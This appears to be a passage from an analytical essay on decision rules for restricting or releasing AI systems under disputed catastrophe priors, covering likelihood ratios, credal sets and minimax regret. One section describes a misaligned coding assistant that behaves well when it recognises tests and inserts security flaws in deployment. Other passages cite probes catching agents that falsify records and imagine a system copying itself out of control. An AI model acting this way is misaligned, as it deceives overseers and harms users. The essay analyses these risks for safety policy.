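At k = 100, a positive result from any of these tests has a likelihood ratio far above 2.6, so everyone restricts. After a negative result, people with the 3% prior join those with the 0.38% prior in proceeding, but someone with the 10% prior still restricts, because the result's likelihood ratio is slightly above their threshold of 0.09. Someone with the 50% prior needs a likelihood ratio below 0.01 to proceed, which requires a test that flags more than 99% of dangerous systems. Reducing false positives barely helps, because it hardly changes the strength of a negative result.

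A test can settle the decision whichever result it gives only if the ratio of its positive to its negative likelihood ratio is larger than the ratio of the prior odds at the top of the disputed band to those at the bottom. For priors from 0.38% to 50%, the odds differ by a factor of 262, and only the test with a 1% false-positive rate meets the condition, with a ratio of 891. Even for that test, k must be between about 2.9 and 9.9. Otherwise the threshold prior after one of the two results falls inside the band, and the decision still depends on which prior is right. If the credible priors run only from 0.38% to 3%, all three tests can settle the decision with either result at k = 100.

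Labels such as "strong evidence" have no fixed place on this scale. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a German article on software that reads heart traces, gives a common rule of thumb in which a likelihood ratio above 10 is strong evidence of disease and one from 2 to 5 is weak. At k = 100, a "weak" ratio of 3 is enough for someone with the 0.38% prior to restrict, but at k = 10 the same person would need a ratio of 26.

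Whether a test can change someone's decision also depends on their prior. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical model from 1980 with three zones. Doctors neither test nor treat if disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is probable enough, and test first in between. Similar zones apply to AI systems. If the test costs nothing and k = 100, a test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate can change the decision only for people with priors between 0.11% and 8.3%. Someone with a 10% prior would restrict the system whatever the result.

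Detectors of AI misbehavior can fall well short of 90% sensitivity when their false-positive rates are low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on records of AI agents at work. With a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe flagged 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. Taken at face value, these rates give a flag a likelihood ratio of 28 and the absence of a flag a ratio of 0.44. At k = 100, a ratio of 0.44 would not change the decision for any of the four priors. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification, and the absence of a flag had a ratio of 0.82, which is almost no evidence.

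These ratios may also be too high, because the false-positive rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. If each run had ten independent neutral turns and one flagged turn were enough to flag the run, the 2% cut-off would flag 18% of clean runs, and the likelihood ratio of a flag would drop from 28 to about 3. Falsification in one run is also not the same as danger in the system as a whole.

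Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Brümmer and de Villiers follow a rule of thumb that a measured error rate is reliable only if the test has made at least 30 errors of that kind. Confirming a 1% false-positive rate therefore takes about 3,000 safe cases. For a positive result to have a likelihood ratio of 262, enough to cross the whole band from bottom to top, a test with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of 0.34%. Confirming that rate would take about 8,700 safe cases.

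Speaker-recognition developers ran into this problem in 2010, when NIST, the US standards agency that ran the field's evaluations, changed the prior and error penalties it used for scoring. The effective prior fell from about 9% to 0.1%, which raised the evidence threshold from about 10 to about 1,000. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems for the new threshold, and that the evaluators had underestimated how many trials the evaluation would need. A safety test developed for people with one prior could be similarly unreliable at the threshold that a different prior requires.

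### Tests that a system can recognise

Passing many tests can look like enough evidence even for someone with a 50% prior. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests. The assistant is either aligned and writes secure code, or misaligned and prefers to insert security flaws. If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws in 1% of tasks at random, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing every test. On that assumption, a perfect score would lead people with any of the four priors to proceed at any cost ratio below about 23,000.

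A misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real use can behave well in every test and insert flaws afterwards. An aligned assistant also passes, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The passes are no evidence either way, so running more tests changes nobody's decision.

In a more hopeful version, the assistant can't tell the difference and picks the rate of flaws that serves its goals best, weighing what the flaws achieve against the risk of getting caught. In the simplest case its best choice is about one flaw per 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.37. At k = 100, someone with a 3% prior still restricts after a pass, because 0.37 is above their threshold of 0.32.

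Running more tests would barely change the 0.37, because the assistant's best rate of flaws falls as the number of tests rises. But more testing still reduces the harm. Over 10,000 real uses, this assistant would insert about 10 flaws, compared with 100 for the one that inserts them at random in 1% of tasks. If the harm from a miss is proportional to the number of flaws, k is a tenth as large. Testing can therefore make proceeding more reasonable even when it provides little evidence of safety. Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations, and they warn that a system might cause harm in ways that no test would detect.

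### Varying one input or several

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's uncertain inputs to see how its results change. A one-way analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. A two-way analysis changes two together, as the table of priors and cost ratios does. A threshold analysis finds the value of an input at which the best action changes, such as the break-even probability.

Medical researchers use all three. *Neoadjuvant therapy versus upfront surgery for potentially resectable pancreatic cancer* compares giving treatment before surgery with operating first. With the other inputs fixed, treatment first was better if more than 51.04% of the patients who received it later had their tumours removed. The researchers also varied two inputs at a time, since a change in the success rate of one approach can move the threshold for the other. *Determining the Best Treatment for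 Coronal Angular Deformity of the Knee Joint* shows a useful way to handle disputed inputs. Published complication rates for one operation ran from 0% to 33.3%, but the researchers tested every value from 0% to 100% to find where the preferred treatment changed. The same kind of analysis for an untested AI system at k = 100 would give a threshold of about 1%, which readers could compare with their own priors.

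One-way analysis is popular because it is easy to interpret, but it misses combinations of extreme values. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) illustrates this with a cube whose dimensions are three inputs. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the faces but never the corners, where all three inputs are extreme. The paper considers the method perfunctory unless the model is linear. The logarithm of the evidence threshold is linear in log-odds and log k, so one-way analysis correctly measures how far the threshold moves. The decision is not linear, because it switches abruptly from proceeding to restricting.

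Suppose the best guess for the prior is 3% but it could be as high as 8%, and the best guess for k is 10 but it could be 30. The system is untested, so the decision-maker restricts only if the evidence threshold is below 1. At the best guesses, the threshold is 3.2. Raising only the prior lowers it to 1.15, and raising only k lowers it to 1.08. A one-way analysis, which varies one input at a time, would therefore always support proceeding. But raising both lowers the threshold to 0.38, so the decision-maker should restrict.

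Varying only the prior also understates the width of the disputed band. With priors from 0.38% to 3%, the band spans a factor of 8 at any fixed k. If k could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, thresholds range from 26 down to 0.032, a factor of about 810. Measured in bits, uncertainty about costs contributes more than twice as much to that width as uncertainty about the prior. With priors from 0.38% to 50% and the same range of k, the band spans a factor of about 26,000, and the prior contributes slightly more than half of the width in bits.

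The losses from each error can be at least this uncertain in practice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks under what conditions people alive today would live longer on average if someone built AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left without it, 1,400 if it goes well and none if it goes badly. A miss therefore loses 40 years and a false alarm loses 1,360, so k is about 0.03 and the break-even probability is 97%. If success would give them only 60 years, a false alarm loses 20 years, k is 2 and the break-even probability falls to 33%.

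That one assumption changes k by a factor of 68, or about 6 bits, which is twice the log-odds gap between the superforecasters and AI experts. In a one-way analysis with k at 0.03, everyone with a prior from 0.38% to 50% should proceed, so the prior makes no difference. With k at 2, someone with the 50% prior should restrict. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them could make k much larger.

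A fuller version of his model allows a delay while researchers make AI safer. It has the same problem with a third input, the rate at which people discount future years of life. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary the initial risk and the speed of safety progress together. If safety work reduces the risk by 1% a year, launching at once is best for every listed initial risk from 1% to 50%. If people also value future years of life 3% less for each year of delay, it is best to wait 29 years when the initial risk is 50%.

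## Which estimates belong in the range of priors

The lowest and highest credible priors set the width of the disputed band, so a decision-maker must judge which published estimates are credible. Averaging the estimates into one number removes the range, but the decision-maker still has to choose which estimates to include, and different ways of averaging the same estimates can lead to different actions.

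### Averaging the estimates or keeping them apart

The alternative is to keep every credible estimate in a credal set. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term, argued that rational people often should not calculate expected utilities from a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem on new evidence. If the members hold 0.38%, 3%, 10% and 50%, and the set also includes every probability in between, it runs from 0.38% to 50%.

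Here is what three common averages make of the same four numbers.

| Method | Combined prior | Evidence threshold at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.8% | 0.53 |
| Median | 6.5% | 1.4 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 1.7 |

With an untested system and k = 10, the arithmetic mean recommends restricting and the other two recommend proceeding.

The low estimates barely affect the arithmetic mean. The 50% estimate contributes 12.5 of its 15.8 percentage points, and changing the 0.38% to one in a million would lower the mean by less than a tenth of a point. How extreme the highest and lowest estimates are doesn't affect the median, so it would stay at 6.5% if the 50% became 99%.

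The geometric mean of odds multiplies the four odds, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability, which amounts to averaging the log-odds. Both the lowest and highest estimates affect it. Replacing 0.38% with 0.01% lowers it from 5.7% to 2.4%, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that ordinary means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. All three methods discard the size of the disagreement. Four people who all said 5.7% would produce the same geometric mean as these four, whose highest and lowest odds differ by a factor of 262.

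There is a good argument for the arithmetic mean. Expected cost is proportional to the probability of danger, so someone who gives each of the four estimates a one-in-four chance of being right should use their mean. Levi would reject the premise that an estimate has a chance of being right. He imagines two people, George and Tony, who start with different probabilities and suspend judgment between them. Levi argues that a claim about what George believes is true or false, but that George's probability judgment itself is neither. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how likely George's number is to be right.

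Equal-weight averaging also gives different answers depending on when the analyst does it. Suppose a reassuring test result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Averaging the four priors and then updating gives a 1.8% probability of danger, while updating each prior and then averaging gives 2.6%. At k = 45 the break-even probability is 2.2%, so the two orders lead to different actions. They give the same answer if the analyst, when updating, also gives more weight to the estimates that predicted the result better. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer in either order, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

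### Rules for admitting an estimate

The philosopher James Joyce thinks the range should include all and only the probabilities compatible with the evidence, as Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If we know that an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, only a 50% probability of drawing a black marble is compatible with the evidence. If we don't know the mixture, many more probabilities are. Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

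Compatibility is harder to judge outside urn cases. Vallinder gives the example of a friend who loves spicy food and might order an extremely hot curry tonight. Probabilities of 0.1% and 90% both seem unreasonable, but no known chance rules them out. Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is more like the curry case than the urn case, so a decision-maker needs practical rules.

Eleven published figures can be used to test such rules. The lowest is Yann LeCun's 0.01%. In the 2022 tournament, the median was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds 4.75% for the tournament's experts on existential risk in general. The latest median from AI researchers, Evan Hubinger's estimate and the median answer from language models are all 10%. The figure from the existential-security summit is 25%, and Geoffrey Irving's is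 50%. Shendruk also lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book predicting that AI will kill everyone, at above 95%.

The table applies each rule separately, treating "above 80%" as 80% and so on. The last column gives the width of the disputed band as a ratio of odds.

| Rule | Figures it removes | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
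| None | None | 0.01%–95% | 190,000 |
| Same event and deadline (AI causes extinction by 2100) | All except the three tournament medians | 0.38%–4.75% | 13 |
| Stated reasoning | AI researchers' median | 0.01%–95% | 190,000 |
| Strong forecasting record | All except the superforecasters' median | 0.38% | 1 |
| Knowledge of AI | Superforecasters, general existential-risk experts, language models | 0.01%–95% | 190,000 |
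| Independence | Language models | 0.01%–95% | 190,000 |
| Trim two from each end | LeCun, superforecasters, Hendrycks, Yudkowsky | 3%–50% | 32 |

**Event and deadline.** This rule is the easiest to defend because it excludes only forecasts of something else and requires no opinion about who is competent. But a forecast that fails the rule can still be informative. Hubinger puts extinction within the next decade at over 10%, which implies a probability of over 10% by 2100. Counting it raises the top of the range from 4.75% to at least 10%.

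The decision-maker also has to choose which event the prior covers. If that event includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, the closest estimates are the AI researchers' 5% within 100 years and the summit's 25% by 2100, although the summit's question did not specify AI as the cause. The range is then 5% to 25%, which does not overlap with the 0.38% to 4.75% for extinction.

**Stated reasoning.** Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained to Scientific American that respondents to the AI Impacts survey do not have to back up their predictions. The objection is fair, but requiring reasons would remove the survey's figure, which is in the middle of the list, and leave the extremes. Yudkowsky's figure would stay because he has argued his case at book length, and LeCun's would stay if his general arguments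 about AI count as reasons for it.

The reasons given for an estimate can also be wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal thinks Silver's mistake was probably to ignore the correlation between stages.

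Requiring a strong forecasting record leaves only the 0.38% estimate. Requiring knowledge of AI, and counting only the tournament's groups, leaves only the 3% estimate. At k = 100 these estimates lead to opposite actions for an untested system, so the choice of rule determines the decision. But the two groups' short-range forecasting records were about equal. If a measured record is enough, the experts qualify again and the range returns to 0.38% to 4.75%.

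**Independence.** Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose an analyst added all 241 language models to the four priors from the first table and treated each model as an independent estimate of 10%. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all be about 10%. But if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

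Some of Kauk's results are consistent with the models drawing their estimates from a shared source. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released afterwards, perhaps because newer models share more training data, including published estimates. But a shared source doesn't explain as well why the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for expensive ones, which are usually more capable. This rise suggests the models aren't simply repeating one number. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training.

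Excluding the models leaves the range unchanged, since their answers lie well inside it. This is an advantage of using a credal set instead of an average, because repeating an estimate already in the range does not change the range. People copy each other's estimates too. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess of 5% could become a community's moderate position, though a guess of 0.1% would have done so just as easily.

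Trimming the extreme estimates treats being unusual as evidence of being wrong. The result also depends on what counts as one estimate. In the table, trimming discards the median of a whole group of superforecasters as though it were one person's unusual opinion.

These rules therefore work better for weighting estimates than for excluding them. The estimates that match on event and deadline support a range from 0.38% to at least 10%, or to 50% if Irving meant this century.

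### The argument against using any of these numbers

A more radical answer is to admit none of the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on them. The two computer scientists reposted the essay in October 2026, and in a new preface Narayanan and Kapoor say that current estimates are no more rigorous. They accept forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their argument runs as follows:

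1. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so with more than controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A number carries no authority by itself.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: past observations of similar cases, a reliable model of how the event comes about, or a record of good forecasts.
3. AI extinction has no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.
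4. No validated theory fills the gap. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones because the system is physical. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance.
5. Nobody has a record that would identify the best forecasters of AI extinction, because the event is unlike those they have forecast before, may be very rare and lies far in the future.
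6. The probabilities therefore lack the justification that policy requires, and governments should reject policies, such as restricting AI development, that depend on them.

The premise about reference classes is strong for extinction. titotal shows that even abundant data can be nearly useless when extrapolated that far. Researchers fitted a curve to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. The premise is weaker for narrower dangers, such as a system trying to evade its operators' controls, because developers can observe many systems.

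Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise about records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. The essay estimates that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic scoring rule to have a 95% chance of ranking the better one first. That figure assumes that they answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event also had a true probability below 1%. Overestimating rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but a thousand resolved questions about other rare events would still provide little evidence about AI.

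The argument is weakest where it moves from unreliable numbers to rejecting restrictions. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander points out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk because they think those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a judgment about how bad an unjustified restriction is, so it belongs in the cost ratio and doesn't make a low probability better supported.

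The decision also implies a prior even when the decision-maker refuses to state one. For example, letting an untested system proceed at k = 100 implies a probability of danger below about 1%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an objection from Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, that behaviour cannot always reveal what someone wants. The same applies to what someone believes. A person who is undecided between two options still has to pick one. If one of two bets improves slightly, someone who considered them equally good will now prefer the improved one, but someone who was undecided may remain so. The implied prior therefore describes the policy, and the officials behind it may not believe anything so definite. It is still worth calculating, because the public can then ask whether anyone would defend a figure below 1%.

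Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander adds that such policies should also be good if the risk is high. People can agree on a policy that passes both tests without agreeing on a prior. But when the choice is whether to restrict a particular system or proceed with it, often no option passes both tests.

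### Ranges that are too wide

If every estimate is included, the range of priors can be too wide to guide a decision. With priors from 0.01% to 95%, everyone would restrict an untested system only if the cost ratio k were above 9,999, and everyone would proceed only if k were below about 0.05. At any ratio in between, they would disagree. Testing would rarely resolve the disagreement. At k = 100, everyone would agree to restrict only after a result about 100 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one, and would agree to proceed only after a result about 1,900 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Even a test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and flags only 1% of safe ones cannot produce either result.

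Some theorists think this accurately describes ignorance. The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that when people have little or no information, reasoning cannot be expected to reveal "a uniquely reasonable course of action". But a regulator still has to act, so it needs either a narrower range of priors or a rule for choosing when priors in the range support different actions.

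A range can also be so wide that evidence has no effect on one of its ends, because a prior of 0 or 1 stays the same whatever the likelihood ratio. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Including the tournament's seven estimates of exactly zero would keep the bottom of the range at zero, even if a system had begun to cause the catastrophe.

The range of priors has to stop a fixed distance short of both 0 and 1. Suppose it excludes only 0 and 1 themselves, and a result arrives with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A prior of one in a billion rises to about one in a million, but a prior of one in a trillion rises only to about one in a billion. Because there is always a smaller prior, the posteriors still cover everything between 0 and 1. If the range instead runs from 0.38% to 50%, the same result moves it to between 79% and 99.9%.

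Walley considered total inertia a natural consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that priors "close to vacuous" can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Joyce also accepts inertia in some cases. Vallinder argues that the problem is much more general than Joyce recognises. If the evidence alone determines which probabilities are in the set, people who start with almost no evidence must include almost every probability, and then learn almost nothing about most questions. He concludes that the choice of the initial set must be largely subjective. For AI risk, that means someone must choose a lower limit that the evidence does not determine.

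One proposal is to discard priors that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 1% of safe ones, and it flags the system in question. The probability of that result was 45.5% under a 50% prior and 1% under a prior of zero. Suppose also that 50% is the highest prior in the range, and that the rule discards any prior that gave the result less than a twentieth of the probability the best prior gave it. The rule would then remove every prior below 1.4%. This raises the lower limit above zero, but it also removes the superforecasters' 0.38% after one positive test, which could be a false alarm.

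Setting the lower limit high out of modesty is risky too. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks being 99% sure that it won't would be overconfident, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

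## Choosing one threshold for a whole range of priors

A decision-maker who keeps a range of priors instead of averaging them still has to pick one action. Robust Bayesian analysis, whose standard definitions come from James Berger's 1985 textbook on decision theory, starts by running the ordinary Bayesian calculation for every prior in the range and checking how much the answer changes. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes as the most common method in climate economics when nobody can settle on one set of probabilities.

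The credible priors here run from 0.38% to 50%. If the likelihood ratio of the evidence falls outside the disputed band, they all lead to the same decision, so nobody has to settle which prior is right. At k = 10 the band runs from 0.1 to 26, so a result with a likelihood ratio of 5 falls inside it. The posteriors then run from 1.9% to 83%, on both sides of the break-even probability of 9.1%, so the decision still depends on the prior.

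### When the choice counts as open

Theorists have proposed several criteria for deciding which actions are acceptable under a set of priors. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) credits E-admissibility to Isaac Levi and interval dominance to Henry Kyburg.

- An action is E-admissible if it has the lowest expected cost under at least one prior in the set.
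- It is maximal if no other action is better under every prior.
- It survives interval dominance unless its lowest possible expected cost is above another action's highest.

With two actions, E-admissibility and maximality always give the same result. If proceeding is better than restricting under every prior, then restricting is not best under any prior, so it fails both tests.

Interval dominance is usually more lenient because it may compare one action's expected loss under one prior with another action's expected loss under a different prior. Here it compares both actions under the same prior. Restricting has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lowest at U, and proceeding has an expected loss of k × p, which is highest at U. The test rules out restricting if 1 − U is greater than k × U, or equivalently if U is below 1/(1 + k). By the same argument at L, it rules out proceeding if L is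 above 1/(1 + k). All three criteria therefore leave the choice open exactly when the break-even probability, 1/(1 + k), lies between L and U.

When there are more than two options, decision rules for a range of probabilities can disagree. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Three bets are E-admissible, four are maximal and five remain under interval dominance. The bet with the best worst-case expected gain pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and it isn't the best bet under any probability in the range. A regulator with many options could face the same disagreement, but one choosing only between restricting and proceeding does not.

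### Two rules for an open choice

Two well-known rules let a decision maker choose an action without settling on a single prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces them to the statistician Abraham Wald and to Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in 1951. Wald judged each action by its worst possible outcome. Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed judging each action by how far it could fall short of the best available one. The paper applies the theory to whether AI can outperform people at drawing conclusions from missing data. It does not discuss danger thresholds, but the rules apply to any choice under uncertainty.

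Applied to a set of priors, Wald's idea becomes the rule of worst-case expected cost. Restricting is most expensive if the prior is L, when it costs 1 − L. Proceeding is most expensive if the prior is U, when it costs k × U. The decision-maker therefore restricts if k × U > 1 − L, or:

restrict when k > (1 − L)/U

For priors from 0.38% to 50% the cut-off is k = 0.9962/0.5, or about 2.0.

Savage's idea becomes minimax regret. The regret of an action is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best action under the same prior. Proceeding has its largest regret at U, and restricting has its largest regret at L:

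A = k × U − (1 − U) = (1 + k) × U − 1
B = (1 − L) − k × L = 1 − (1 + k) × L

The decision-maker restricts if A is greater than B, which simplifies to:

restrict when (L + U)/2 > 1/(1 + k)

Minimax regret compares the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. The midpoint here is 25.2%, and the cut-off is k = 3.0.

If an action is wrong under prior p, its regret is (1 + k) times the distance between p and the break-even probability. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes the same point about doctors, whose loss from choosing the wrong treatment depends on how far the true probability of illness is from the threshold. Proceeding has its greatest regret at the upper end of the range and restricting at the lower end, so restricting is the safer choice when the upper end is farther from break-even. *Policy Learning under Unobserved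 Confounding* (2025) derives an equivalent rule for choosing a medical or social treatment when the data only give bounds on its effect. The rule is to treat if the sum of the two bounds is positive.

Worst-case expected cost and minimax regret disagree when k is between 2.0 and 3.0. At k = 2.5, the highest expected cost is 1.25 for proceeding and 0.996 for restricting, so worst-case expected cost favors restricting. But the 1.25 arises when the prior is 50%, and even restricting would then cost 0.5. Minimax regret subtracts this unavoidable cost, which leaves a maximum regret of 0.75 for proceeding and 0.99 for restricting, so it favors proceeding.

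*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which give the same choice only in special cases. With two actions, their cut-offs are the same when L and U add up to 100%, as they do under complete ignorance (a range from 0% to 100%). Both rules then restrict whenever k is above 1. If L and U add up to less than 100%, as they do in most published estimates, worst-case expected cost restricts at lower values of k than the other rule does.

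For the narrower range from 0.38% to 3%, the cut-offs are k = 33 for worst-case expected cost and k = 58 for minimax regret. Someone who adopted the 3% prior would restrict an untested system above k = 32, so worst-case expected cost gives nearly the same cut-off as the most pessimistic credible forecast. Minimax regret is roughly equivalent to using half that forecast as the prior when the lower end of the range, L, is much smaller than the upper end, U.

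Both rules assume that restricting a dangerous system causes no loss. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) drops the equivalent assumption in a medical problem that Charles Manski has studied. It considers an aggressive treatment that neutralises the disease and leaves the patient equally well off whether or not they would have become ill. The AI equivalent is a delay that causes a loss of one unit whether or not the system is dangerous. The break-even probability is then 1/k, and the cut-offs for the wide range become 2.0 and 4.0. The change matters only for minimax regret, and only slightly.

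### Restricting part of the way

Minimax regret can do better if the decision-maker is allowed to restrict only partly. Suppose a fraction f of the system's use is restricted and costs are proportional to use. If the prior is U, the regret is (1 − f) × A, because only the unrestricted part was a mistake. If the prior is L, it is f × B. A larger f lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

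f = A/(A + B)

At k = 10, A is 4.5 and B is 0.96, so the best fraction is 82%. The maximum regret is 0.79, compared with 0.96 for full restriction and 4.5 for proceeding fully. Substituting the formulas for A and B gives a simpler expression, with c as the break-even probability:

f = (U − c)/(U − L)

The fraction is the share of the range above break-even. The table shows what each rule recommends for an untested system with priors from 0.38% to 50%.

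| Cost ratio k | Break-even probability | Worst-case expected cost | Minimax regret | Minimax regret, partial restriction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | Proceed | Proceed | Restrict 20% |
| 2.5 | 29% | Restrict | Proceed | Restrict 43% |
| 10 | 9.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict 82% |
| 100 | 1.0% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict 99% |

Worst-case expected cost can also recommend a fraction, but it makes little use of the forecasts. The best fraction is k/(1 + k) for any range that leaves the choice open. At k = 10, that is 91% whether the priors run from 0.38% to 50% or from 5% to 20%. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, say that in treatment problems the worst-case criterion often gives no way to choose between policies, which is why a growing literature uses regret.

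The practical meaning of a fraction depends on how the harm arises. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) list three readings: treating a fixed share of the population, randomizing separately for each person, or holding a single lottery for everyone. They treat the three as equivalent in their model but accept that the readings may differ in practice.

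Giving a model to 18% of its intended users makes sense if each user adds a similar amount of risk, as when people might use the model for fraud or follow bad medical advice from it. A staged release also makes sense, provided that the developer can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Early users' experience may also reveal more about the danger, an advantage of staged release that the calculation above leaves out.

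Releasing a system to only a fraction of users is a bad idea if even a small release exposes everyone to the full danger. A system that could copy itself out of its developer's control might do so from a small trial. Releasing it to 18% of users would then give a loss of k if it is dangerous, the same as a full release, and a loss of 0.82 if it is safe, when a full release would give no loss. The partial release is never better than a full release, and it is worse if the system is safe. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is similar, because one recipient can pass them on to everybody else.

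A lottery that restricts the system with 82% probability avoids this problem in theory, because the whole system is either released or restricted. But its guarantee holds only on average over draws. If the lottery selects release and the prior should have been 50%, the regret is 4.5. A regulator would also struggle to explain to the public why chance decided the matter.

### Setting a cut-off on test evidence

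The midpoint rule applies to decisions made without further evidence. When a test is available, the decision-maker has to choose a cut-off for its result, and the same principle of minimising the largest regret gives a different answer.

*Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) uses the fact that a fixed cut-off has an expected cost that is a straight line when plotted against the prior. The cut-off fixes how often the test misses dangerous systems and how often it flags safe ones, and the prior only determines how much weight each error gets:

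expected cost = p × k × (miss rate) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate)

The loss from each cut-off, plotted against the prior, is a straight line. The best cut-off for a given prior is the one whose line is lowest there, and these lowest points form a curve that bends downwards. A cut-off's regret is its line minus this curve, so it bends upwards (it is convex), and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. To find a cut-off's largest regret, the decision-maker can therefore ignore all the priors between L and U, however many forecasters hold them.

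Raising the cut-off lets more dangerous systems through and stops fewer safe ones. Within the range of cut-offs that some credible prior supports, this increases the regret at U and reduces the regret at L, so the best cut-off is the one where the two regrets are equal.

In this example, an indicator of danger is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for safe systems and 2 for dangerous ones. The decision-maker restricts any system that scores above a cut-off. A score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(2x − 2), so a score of 1 is no evidence either way. The best cut-off for a prior p is 1 plus half the natural logarithm of the evidence threshold for that prior. The table compares four cut-offs at k = 10.

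| Cut-off chosen for | Score | Evidence threshold | Safe systems restricted | Dangerous systems let through | Regret if the prior is 0.38% | Regret if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prior of 0.38% | 2.63 | 26 | 0.4% | 74% | 0 | 3.33 |
| Minimax regret | 0.67 | 0.51 | 25% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The midpoint prior, 25.2% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 35% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| A prior of 50% | −0.15 | 0.10 | 56% | 2% | 0.53 | 0 |

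The zeros illustrate a result in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008): a cut-off designed for one prior has zero regret only if that prior is the true one. If the true prior is 50% and the decision-maker uses the superforecasters' cut-off, the regret is 3.33, about six times the regret from the opposite mistake.

The minimax-regret cut-off is the one somebody with a prior of 16.3% would choose, well below the midpoint of 25.2%. Putting the midpoint into the ordinary formula is therefore a mistake once a test is available. It would unnecessarily restrict about another 10% of all safe systems, and its largest regret would be 0.32 instead of 0.22. The test also makes the dispute matter much less, since the largest regret without it was 0.96, or 0.79 with partial restriction.

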